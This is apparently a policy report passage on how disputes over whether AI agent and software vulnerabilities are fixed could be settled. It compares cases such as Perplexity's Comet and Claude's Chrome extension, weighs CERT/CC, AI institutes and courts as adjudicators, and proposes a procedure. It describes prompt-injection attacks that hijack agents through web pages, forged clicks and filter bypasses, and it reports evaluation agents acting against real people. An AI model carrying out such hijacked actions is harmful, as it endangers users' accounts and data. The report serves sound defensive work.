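The rival's bias matters most when its verdict decides whether a vendor has met a deadline. If the vendor's own claim is enough to meet the deadline, the vendor may benefit from making a partial fix that takes less work. If the finder decides, the vendor may complete the repair and still be judged to have failed. Finishing the repair lowers the chance of an "unfixed" verdict from 90 percent to 5 with the neutral tester, but only from 95 percent to 40 with the biased rival. The vendor therefore still has a reason to finish under the biased rival, but a weaker one.

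## What the cases share, and who could decide

Vendors and finders often just contradict each other, but in several disputes someone found out who was right. The times below start at the vendor's claim of a fix, except in SquareX's case, where they start at SquareX's report.

| Disputed fix | Who claimed it | Who contested it | Contester's interest | Could outsiders test it? | Who settled it | How long it took |
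|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | Perplexity | Brave | Makes a rival browser | Only the current version | Nobody | Open since August 2025 |
| Comet, hidden interface | Nobody (Perplexity denied the flaw) | SquareX | Sells browser security | Easily for about a day | Nobody, though Perplexity switched the interface off | One day to the switch-off |
| Comet, local files | Perplexity | Zenity | Sells agent security | Yes, without the code | Perplexity, by accepting Zenity's retest | 4 days |
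| Claude's Chrome extension | Anthropic | LayerX, then Manifold | Security companies | Yes, with the code | The Hacker News, for version 1.0.80 | 69 days |
| Windows printing program | Microsoft | Project Zero | Part of Google | Yes | Microsoft, by accepting the report | 107 days |
| SharePoint | Microsoft | Attackers, in effect | Theft and spying | Yes | Microsoft, after the break-ins | 11 days |
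| PHP session files | PHP's developers | depthfirst | Security company | Yes, with the code | PHP's developers | 29 days |
| St. Jude's transmitter | St. Jude | MedSec | Had bet against the shares | Only with the device and rare skills | The FDA | About three months |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Tesla | NHTSA | None | Not without Tesla's data | Nobody yet | Three years so far |
| Waymo and school buses | Waymo | A school district | None | Only by watching the cars | Nobody yet | A year so far |

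### How the disputes ended

In every case where someone settled the question, those who said a weakness remained were at least partly right. This doesn't show that people who dispute a fix are usually right, because a finder who wrongly thinks a fix has failed may be corrected by the vendor in private and then have nothing to publish.

Commercial rivalry also does not fully explain these disputes. NHTSA and the Austin school district had nothing to sell, yet their disputes are among the longest, partly because the companies hold most of the data.

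Access to the product matters more. Outsiders could examine Windows, PHP and Claude's extension, and each of those disputes ended. But the FDA reached a judgment on St. Jude's transmitter, which the public couldn't test, because the agency could get evidence from the company. And nobody settled SquareX's dispute with Perplexity, although an old copy of Comet might have been enough to settle it.

The disputes usually ended when the vendor agreed. Anthropic is the main exception. It told Manifold that the fix was incomplete, but left it to a news site to establish publicly what was in the code.

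Many reports never become disputes. OpenAI accepted Zenity's findings about one of its agents within a day, SecurityWeek reported. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* describes another case from November 2026, in which the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal agent. NebuSec itself says Meta has fixed every weakness the firm described. Only the minority of cases where the two sides can't agree would need an adjudicator.

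### Letting users judge

It may be better to have no adjudicator. The vendor and the finder would each publish their position, with enough evidence for others to repeat the test, and users would decide for themselves.

This would be cheap, and it would leave no central body for vendors to capture or sue. It also suits a product that changes every week, since anyone can repeat a test while an official ruling goes out of date. Users face different risks, as the owners of Ray servers did. An adjudicator that accepted every complaint would soon have a backlog. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Ficorilli, a speaker at the DEF CON hacking conference, on AI-written bug reports that are wrong but so convincing that "it may be easier to just say, 'OK, this looks valid enough.'"

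The argument is very strong for flaws in code that anyone can download. Garware could show that PraisonAI's fix was incomplete, and The Hacker News could read the code of Claude's extension, without anyone's permission. A formal ruling would have added little to either finding.

This approach works badly for Comet. The evidence users needed to judge Brave's second finding might also have helped someone attack them. By the time it was safe to publish, Perplexity could have changed the product. SquareX did publish, and its demonstration stopped working within about a day.

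Another problem with letting users judge is that very few of the millions who use Claude's extension could have read its code. In practice, a few skilled people would judge and everybody else would decide whom to believe. That can work, but somebody has to volunteer each time. St. Jude's patients, faced with contradictory expert reviews, needed someone who could weigh the evidence and tell them what to do that night.

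So the case for an adjudicator is strongest where outsiders can't repeat the test, but the adjudicator's work would also be hardest there.

### Nine candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Access to the product | Technical skill | Speed | Cost | Power to make a ruling stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Complete | High | Days | Low | Controls the product, but not what others believe |
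| Rival finder | Low | What customers get | High | Days | Finder pays | Can publish |
| Bounty platform | Weak, since vendors pay it | What the vendor allows | Good for a narrow retest | Days to weeks | Often $50 to $500 a retest | Can change some labels |
| CVE Program | Mixed, since the vendor often decides first | Mostly submitted evidence | Uneven | 134 days in curl's case | Public money and CNAs' time | Controls the record |
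| CERT/CC | Good | Public product, plus what the vendor shares | Good on code | About 45 days to publication | Public money | Can publish without the vendor's consent |
| Government AI institute | Fairly good | Deep, if the vendor agrees | Very high on models | Days to months | Public money | Almost none |
| Test laboratory | Depends on who pays | Bought or granted | High | Probably weeks | High | Reputation, or a contract |
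| Press | Usually good | What customers get | Rarely enough | A week, at best | Low | Publicity |
| Courts | High | Can compel evidence | Borrowed from experts | Years | Very high | Binding on the parties |

The vendor has the best access but is the least independent judge of its own fix. Some vendors also have no way to receive a complaint. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 percent of the 264 vendors it examined offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. If a vendor has no reporting channel, a finder who thinks its fix has failed may have nobody to tell except the public.

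A finder that competes with the vendor can't credibly judge whether its own complaint has been resolved, though it is often the only party willing to pay for a retest. In the CVE Program, MITRE describes its CNA of Last Resort as a neutral third party without commercial interests, but leaves coordination to the finder and the vendor.

The press did better than its reputation in the Claude case, where The Hacker News inspected the extension and published its findings a week after Manifold's last test. But no editor has a duty to inspect the next extension, and most coverage of Brave's finding repeated what Brave had written.

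### CERT/CC: both positions on one page

CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, is the closest existing thing to a neutral host. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. If the vendor is a CNA and declines to assign an identifier, CERT/CC can assign one itself. It also publishes the vendor's side, even when the vendor disagrees with its assessment, and promises to copy word for word any statement the vendor sends after publication.

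Finders have more freedom with CERT/CC than on a bounty platform. CERT/CC has the final say over coordination and what appears on its own site, but finders may publish elsewhere at any time.

CERT/CC already handles AI agents. On January 15, 2026, it notified ModelScope of a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for building agents that can run commands on a computer. An attacker could use prompt injection to get around a filter meant to stop dangerous commands. ModelScope never sent a statement, so CERT/CC published on March 2, a day past its usual limit. In *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), CERT/CC judges the filter insufficient, tells users how to limit the damage, and lists the vendor's status as "Unknown". CERT/CC made this technical judgment about whether a protection works without the vendor's cooperation, which is very close to what an adjudicator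 would do.

However, CERT/CC's published steps don't include deciding whether a patch worked, or give the finder a way to demand a decision. CERT/CC does try to check that a report is correct when it arrives, and it helps the vendor develop and test patches "if necessary". But it can turn down a valid case because it lacks the time or staff.

CERT/CC's work on AI is growing. It now receives reports from FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff and a separate AI incident team review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected vendor. This process would have suited Brave's findings, since several browsers shared the same weakness. But Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were even less aware of such coordinators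 than software security experts were.

CERT/CC also depends on CISA, which sponsors its notes. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the administration had left CISA out of its new task force on AI. This may not affect CERT/CC's budget, but it suggests that CISA is less likely to take on AI disputes.

### Government AI institutes

The American institute, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called CAISI until the government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

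US CAISI and UK AISI both have people who can attack an agent well. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, then found that the flaws could be exploited when combined with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed both flaws within one business day.

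OpenAI doesn't say that CAISI retested the fix. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the two companies' blogs for details. So the public learned of the repair from the vendor, even though a government team had found the flaws.

UK AISI did retest OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, it attacked them, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. No rival finder gets comparable access. The institute judged a series of repairs and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but nobody was disputing those repairs.

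Vendors grant this access voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the British work as an "ongoing voluntary" collaboration meant partly to help developers. If an institute ruled publicly against a vendor, the vendor might be slower to invite it back.

Neither institute offers to settle disputes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, guidelines and evaluations of national security risks among the center's duties. It also says the center should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty would make it awkward for the center to rule on a dispute between an American vendor and a foreign finder.

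The American center's recent work on agents is mostly about standards and guidance. In February 2026, NIST launched a program to support industry standards and research on agent security (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In October, the center and two other agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which advises organizations to verify an agent's containment before restarting it after an incident. But the organizations verify this themselves. The document also defines a "control incident" to exclude actions that an attacker told the agent to take, so prompt injection falls outside its main subject.

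Testing agents also carries risks for the tester. On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it. Since a specialist institute can lose control of a test, so could a magazine or a small laboratory asked to retest a dangerous agent.

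### Test laboratories and the NSS Labs lawsuits

A commercial laboratory could do this work, and some already test agents. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research that the American and British institutes did with Gray Swan, the company whose attackers Anthropic also uses. Gray Swan has the skill, but it would be a poor choice to judge a disputed fix by a vendor it regularly works for.

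Makers of antivirus software have fought over such tests for years. NSS Labs, a Texas laboratory, sold its reports to companies choosing security products and did private tests for vendors, including CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike refused to take part in a public comparison in 2017, but NSS obtained its Falcon product through a reseller and tested it. CrowdStrike cut off NSS's access partway through and asked a federal court to block the results. The judge declined, and NSS published the results it had.

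In May 2019 the two companies settled. NSS withdrew its rating and acknowledged that the results were inaccurate because it had not properly turned on Falcon's preventive features. Customers had been able to read a bad test for more than two years. The terms were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the evidence or the legal bills contributed to the retraction.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) tries to prevent such fights. Its members are security vendors and testers, and their fees pay for it. Under the standard it adopted in 2018, a tester publishes a plan in advance, notifies the vendors and lets them comment. AMTSO then decides whether the tester followed the standard, but not which product works. A tester that refuses to follow the standard simply goes without AMTSO's confirmation.

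In September 2018, NSS sued AMTSO and three vendors, including CrowdStrike, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard. NSS dropped what remained of the case in late 2019, and no court decided whether there had been a boycott. The company closed in 2020, citing the pandemic.

The useful part of AMTSO's approach for agents is that testers publish their plans in advance. Under that rule, Perplexity could have objected to developer mode before SquareX made its video, and a tester of Claude's extension would have to say whether automatic approval was on. But vendors shouldn't control the standard, and a vendor that hosts its agent can cut off a tester even more easily than CrowdStrike did.

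### Advertising review and the courts

American companies that object to a competitor's advertising can complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Challengers pay a filing fee, and companies that support the nonprofit contribute too. NAD's lawyers ask the advertiser for evidence, read both sides' arguments and publish a decision. A simple case can take about 20 business days. The losing advertiser can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board.

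NAD can't force an advertiser to take part or to follow a decision. If an advertiser refuses, NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, which may or may not act. Most advertisers comply, presumably because they would rather change an advertisement than deal with a regulator and may want to use NAD against a competitor later.

Three of its rules would suit disputed fixes very well. The advertiser has to support its claim, so a vendor that said "fixed" would have to show how it knew. An advertiser can also submit trade secrets that the challenger doesn't see, which would help with server logs. And the parties agree not to use the decision in their own promotion. For a rival finder, that would remove part of the reward for winning. (Companies don't always like this rule. AT&T sued BBB National Programs in 2025 after it objected to an AT&T campaign that cited NAD's decisions against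 T-Mobile.)

NAD reviews only advertising, though, and doesn't test products. Anthropic's announcement that no attack had succeeded against its newest models might count as advertising. A private HackerOne ticket marked "Resolved" almost certainly wouldn't, and a spokesperson's answer to a reporter probably wouldn't either.

Besides going to NAD, a company can sue a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. A court can compel both sides to hand over documents, and its judgment binds them. Users can't bring such a suit.

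Litigation is very slow. Enigma Software sued Malwarebytes in 2016 because Malwarebytes' security program had begun flagging Enigma's products as threats. Nearly seven years later, in 2023, an appeals court ruled that calling a product "malicious" or a "threat" was a factual claim that Enigma could challenge, but this only allowed the case to go ahead. An AI agent in a similar dispute might go through hundreds of versions in that time.

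A vendor could also use the same law to sue a rival that calls the vendor's fix incomplete. A small security company might withdraw a true finding because, unlike a large one, it can't afford to defend itself. St. Jude's lawsuit didn't stop MedSec, but it helped keep some supporting evidence from the public. Courts are better suited to punishing a company that has lied than to telling users whether the current version is safe.

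### Separating the host from the tester

CERT/CC would be the best organization to handle disputes over fixes. It already publishes the vendor's objections next to its own assessment, and it can act when the vendor doesn't respond. It is less clearly qualified to test a language model's behavior. UK AISI and the better laboratories have that skill, but the institute works by invitation and the laboratories need someone to pay them. If CERT/CC chose the tester, the vendor and the finder could share the cost without either of them hiring the tester.

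Even this arrangement could not force a vendor to hand over its logs or an old version of a hosted agent. Only a regulator or a court could do that. If the vendor refused, CERT/CC could still publish the refusal and record the fix as unverified.

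## A procedure for settling a disputed fix

CERT/CC is well placed to host disputes over fixes, but it has no written procedure for deciding them. Researchers have proposed many parts of such a procedure, mostly for other purposes.

### What existing proposals cover

FLARE-AI handles the start of the process. A finder fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and can send the report to several vendors, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI's eight steps run from classifying the flaw to sending the report, and none of them checks a repair. Longpre and colleagues designed it to keep no copy of a report by default, which protects secrets but means it can't store a test for someone to repeat later.

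Of the work this section builds on, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) come closest to settling disputes in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They argue that the vendor shouldn't be the only judge of a reported flaw. A finder whose report the vendor rejects could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them from time to time, because the flaw may return in a later model. But the appeal is about whether a flaw exists, not whether it has been fixed, and the proposal doesn't specify who would pay the panel.

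DEF CON hosted a trial of part of this plan in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Longpre and colleagues write that an independent panel mediated disputes there. In McGregor and colleagues' account, however, the people who ruled on the reports represented OLMo's own safety program, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The trial is good evidence that a panel can review many claims about a model's behavior quickly, but nobody has yet tested whether an independent panel could overrule a vendor.

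Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose that independent organizations run an attack on the vulnerable version, a harmless control and the repaired version. The attack should work only on the vulnerable version. Their software gave the right answer in all 675 test cases, but they had constructed the cases themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose who should appoint and pay outside testers of AI products. Many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet.

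### A shared vocabulary

The vendor and the finder first need to mean the same thing by "fixed". Five labels would cover the disputes so far:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unfixed | The reported attack works about as often as before and does about as much harm |
| Mitigated | The vendor has made the attack rarer or less harmful but hasn't ruled it out |
| Partly fixed | The reported attack no longer works, but a variant with the same root cause does |
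| Fixed | No attack tried works, and a tester has confirmed that the vendor removed the root cause or blocked the harm in code |
| Unverified | No independent tester has been able to check |

Each label needs a version and a date or, for a hosted agent, the date and time of the test. The list leaves out "resolved" and "duplicate" because they describe a ticket, and "accepted risk" because it describes a decision about a flaw. A vendor could add accepted risk as a note beside "mitigated".

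Under these definitions, training a model to resist more attacks isn't enough to change a vulnerability's status from "mitigated" to "fixed". *ACaM* (2026), which looked for vulnerabilities in AI agents, concludes that prompt injection through outside content "remains open by construction". A particular harm can still count as "fixed", for example if the vendor makes it impossible for the agent to open the user's email while summarizing a page.

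### The steps

The following procedure is a proposal built from the disputes and the research above. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

1. Day 0: The finder, having given the vendor five days to respond privately, files a challenge with CERT/CC. It includes a sealed copy of the test and a log of every attempt, including failures. CERT/CC runs the test once as a first check, or more often if the attack works only sometimes.
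2. Day 3: The vendor states what it changed, in which version and when, how it tested the change, and whether it claims to have stopped one attack or a whole class. It keeps the disputed version available for testing.
3. Day 3: Both sides publish their commercial interests, including competing products, investments and any recent talks about buying each other.
4. Day 4: CERT/CC appoints a tester and writes down the question and the test plan.
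5. Days 5 to 11: The tester replays the attack, tries fresh variants and, where possible, inspects the root cause.
6. Day 14: CERT/CC publishes a ruling of a page or two, with the status, the reasons, the number of attempts and anything the tester couldn't check.
7. Day 21: This is the last day for either side to appeal, once, to three people who had no part in the first test. The ruling stands in the meantime.
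8. Later: Anyone with new evidence can ask CERT/CC to reopen the case.

Two weeks is quick for a ruling, but an agent can change in that time. Anthropic released a new version of Claude's Chrome extension about every six days between late May and early July 2026, so this ruling would be about two versions behind.

The sealed copy is an encrypted file. CERT/CC publishes its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. Brave had good reason to keep its second test of Comet private, but a published fingerprint would have let it prove later exactly what it had tested. The log is meant to prevent selective evidence. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the failures. Spot checks also caught several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

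While judging reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that OLMo's safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected. The vendor should therefore list in its statement the settings it considers normal, or the tester may spend a week attacking the wrong configuration.

Writing the plan first, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, keeps the tester from stopping after ten failures or carrying on until something works. The tester should first run the attack on the old version. If it fails there, something is wrong with the setup, and a failure on the new version is not evidence of a fix. The tester should also check that the agent still does its job, since a fix can introduce new problems, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) warn in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*.

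Good reviewers will sometimes disagree. When three reviewers judged 100 reported flaws in agent skills for *SkillSecurer*, they split two to one on 29 of them, so a reviewer picked at random would have disagreed with the majority on about 10 of the 100. That seems tolerable for a first ruling that can be appealed. Most of the reports that the majority rejected depended on extra assumptions about what an attacker could control, so the question CERT/CC writes down on day 4 should state those assumptions.

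Testers will probably use AI themselves. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the system under test, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A laboratory with no ties to Anthropic would still get a low grade if it used Claude to judge whether an attack on Claude had succeeded, because the judge and the system under test might miss the same thing.

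Adding more copies of the same AI hardly helps. If the mistakes of n testers have a correlation of ρ, the testers are only as useful as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five testers are as useful as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

### Who appoints and pays the tester

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $500, which was often less than it cost to take the required readings, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

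Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. They randomly put about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning.
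- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

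This strongly supports having someone other than the vendor choose and pay the tester. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The Gujarat findings may not apply to AI agents, for three reasons. A second team could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but a hosted agent may have changed by then, and a test of it depends on the tester's ingenuity. In Gujarat all the pressure was to pass the plant, whereas a disputed fix also involves a finder who wants it to fail. Finally, the plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could fine or close them, and CERT/CC has no such power.

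For disputed fixes, CERT/CC could choose testers in rotation from a qualified list. The vendor and the finder could object to a tester for a conflict of interest or lack of skill but couldn't propose someone else. Both would pay into a common fund before they knew who the tester was, though individual finders would pay nothing. Testers would receive a flat fee from the fund, and a second tester would repeat one case in five on a saved copy of the product.

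Linking pay to accuracy is riskier here than in Gujarat, because two honest testers can get different results from the same model. Paying more for each flaw found would be worse, since it would give the tester the same bias as a rival finder. Even with a flat fee, auditors may expect future work to depend on pleasing the company, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. It recommends public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that private auditors appointed by a public body may face more delay and get less access.

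### What stays secret during a dispute

A challenge to a fix shouldn't restart the original embargo. Vendors need time for a first repair. In *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, the median time to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But once the vendor has said the work is done, users may be relying on the fix, so another 120 days of silence would be hard to justify.

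CERT/CC would therefore publish a notice on day 0 with the product's name and version, a general description of the possible harm, steps users can take to protect themselves and the date of the ruling. For Comet, it might have advised people to log out of their email before asking the agent to summarize a page. The attack text, the variants, the relevant code and the vendor's logs would stay private.

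Researchers already publish partial details. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) described flaws in three vendors' agent platforms during a 90-day embargo but withheld the code locations and working attacks. Even a partial notice reveals some information, as Chainguard's search for the PHP flaws showed, so it should describe the harm but not how to carry out the attack.

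If the ruling is "fixed", the finder may publish the details at once if the agent runs only on the vendor's servers, or after 30 days if users have to install an update. If the ruling is anything else, the vendor gets seven days to contain the damage, for example by switching off a feature. After that, the finder may explain how the flaw works but may not publish a ready-made attack. All restrictions end 90 days after the notice. This is harsh on users if the vendor can't fully repair the agent, but without an end date the vendor would have little reason to hurry.

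Active exploitation should end the secrecy sooner, and under this proposal CERT/CC would have 24 hours to decide whether it is occurring. Syed and Khan usefully separate attempted attacks from confirmed break-ins. A confirmed victim, or a captured attack that works on the current version, would be enough for CERT/CC to publish everything users need to defend themselves. If there were only failed attempts, it would issue a more urgent notice. CERT/CC would not have to publish the attack itself in either case.

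### Comet in August 2025

Brave had changed its mind about Perplexity's fix by August 25 at the latest. If it had filed its challenge that day, Comet's users would have received a dated notice the same day and a ruling by September 8.

CERT/CC would have asked whether a page could make Comet act in the user's other accounts when the user had only asked for a summary. Perplexity would have listed its changes since July, including any after Brave's August 13 test. The tester would then have replayed the Reddit comment many times and tried new wordings and new places to hide the instructions.

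On the best reading of the public evidence, the ruling would probably be "partly fixed" for Comet as Perplexity served it on the test dates. If the original comment had still sometimes worked, the right label would have been "mitigated".

Only Perplexity could have restored the July version, so without its help the tester couldn't have confirmed that the test setup worked. No one could have established whether Brave was right on August 13 unless Perplexity had also kept the version from that day. And the ruling would have covered only the attacks that one tester thought of in a week.

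Perplexity couldn't have stopped the case by refusing to take part. The tester could have subscribed to Comet like any customer, and a working attack would have been enough for a finding of "partly fixed" or worse. Perplexity would have needed to cooperate to get a finding of "fixed".

### Claude for Chrome in July 2026

This procedure would have made the case much easier to settle. If Manifold had filed on July 7, the day it found that both flaws it had identified still worked in version 1.0.80, Anthropic would have had to explain by July 10 what it meant by marking the ClaudeBleed ticket "resolved".

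The tester could have downloaded version 1.0.80 and an older one, confirmed that a forged click started a task in both, and searched the code for the missing check. The Hacker News did the code search within a week without special access. The ruling would almost certainly have been "partly fixed in version 1.0.80", with a note that in the default mode the user still had to approve the task. Anthropic could have added that it accepted the remaining risk.

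CERT/CC would probably have declined to rule on Manifold's second flaw alone, since Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to exploit it. But the tester could have spent a day checking whether LayerX's method of opening a side panel that skipped the approval step still worked. That test would have shown whether the second flaw mattered, and nobody has published one for version 1.0.80.

By late November, a classifier approved most actions by default, so the note about user approval would have been out of date. A change like that should reopen the case automatically.

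### Objections

Someone has to pay for this procedure. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, a seven-day test costs $14,000. Repeating one in five tests brings the average to $16,800 per dispute, so 50 disputes a year would cost $840,000. Large vendors could easily afford that, and many code flaws would take a day to test rather than a week. Cheap checks at the start would also reduce the cost, as most reports at DEF CON were sent back by the panel at the first stage of review. Small open-source projects can't pay, and the people who find their flaws often can't either, so those cases would need public money.

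More people would also handle working attacks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and Syed and Khan concede that people can leak what they have legitimately received. CERT/CC can limit the damage, though not remove the risk, by giving the file only to the tester and deleting it when the case is over, apart from an encrypted copy for later retests. This risk should be compared with what happens now, when finders sometimes publish the whole attack because they have no other way to be believed.

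There is no adequate response if the vendor of a hosted agent refuses access. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information, and the "unverified" label serves that purpose here. But they also rely on an arbitrator with legally binding powers, which CERT/CC lacks. Recent state laws don't solve this problem. California will officially recognize independent verification organizations but doesn't require vendors to use them, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028 concern catastrophic risks. A vendor could also use its bounty terms to forbid a finder from filing a challenge.

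Finders could flood the process with claims, especially if they use AI to write them. When the DEF CON panel offered $50 for single examples, it got so many attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules that it stopped paying for them after the first day. *SoK* found that outside maintainers, who have a similar problem, fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the reports finders sent them in bulk. The best defense is to require every challenge to include a test that CERT/CC can run automatically, and to offer no prize for winning. A refundable deposit would discourage more spam but also some honest finders, so CERT/CC should add one only if the automatic check isn't enough.

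Large vendors might capture the process without bribing anyone, because they would supply most of the money and, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Rotation, flat fees and repeat tests should help, as they did in Gujarat, where auditors had plenty of reason to please the plants they audited. But until there are more skilled testers, CERT/CC would sometimes have to appoint a laboratory that has worked for the vendor and disclose this in the ruling.

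The next model update may make a ruling obsolete. CERT/CC could rerun the sealed test after every announced release and at least once a month, and change the status to "unverified" if it can't run the test. This would catch updates that undo a repair, the problem Cattell and colleagues had in mind. It wouldn't catch new attacks, and once the vendor has seen the old one, each repeated pass is weaker evidence that the fix works. For protections that depend on the model's judgment, only another round of fresh attacks can renew the ruling, and that round would also need funding.
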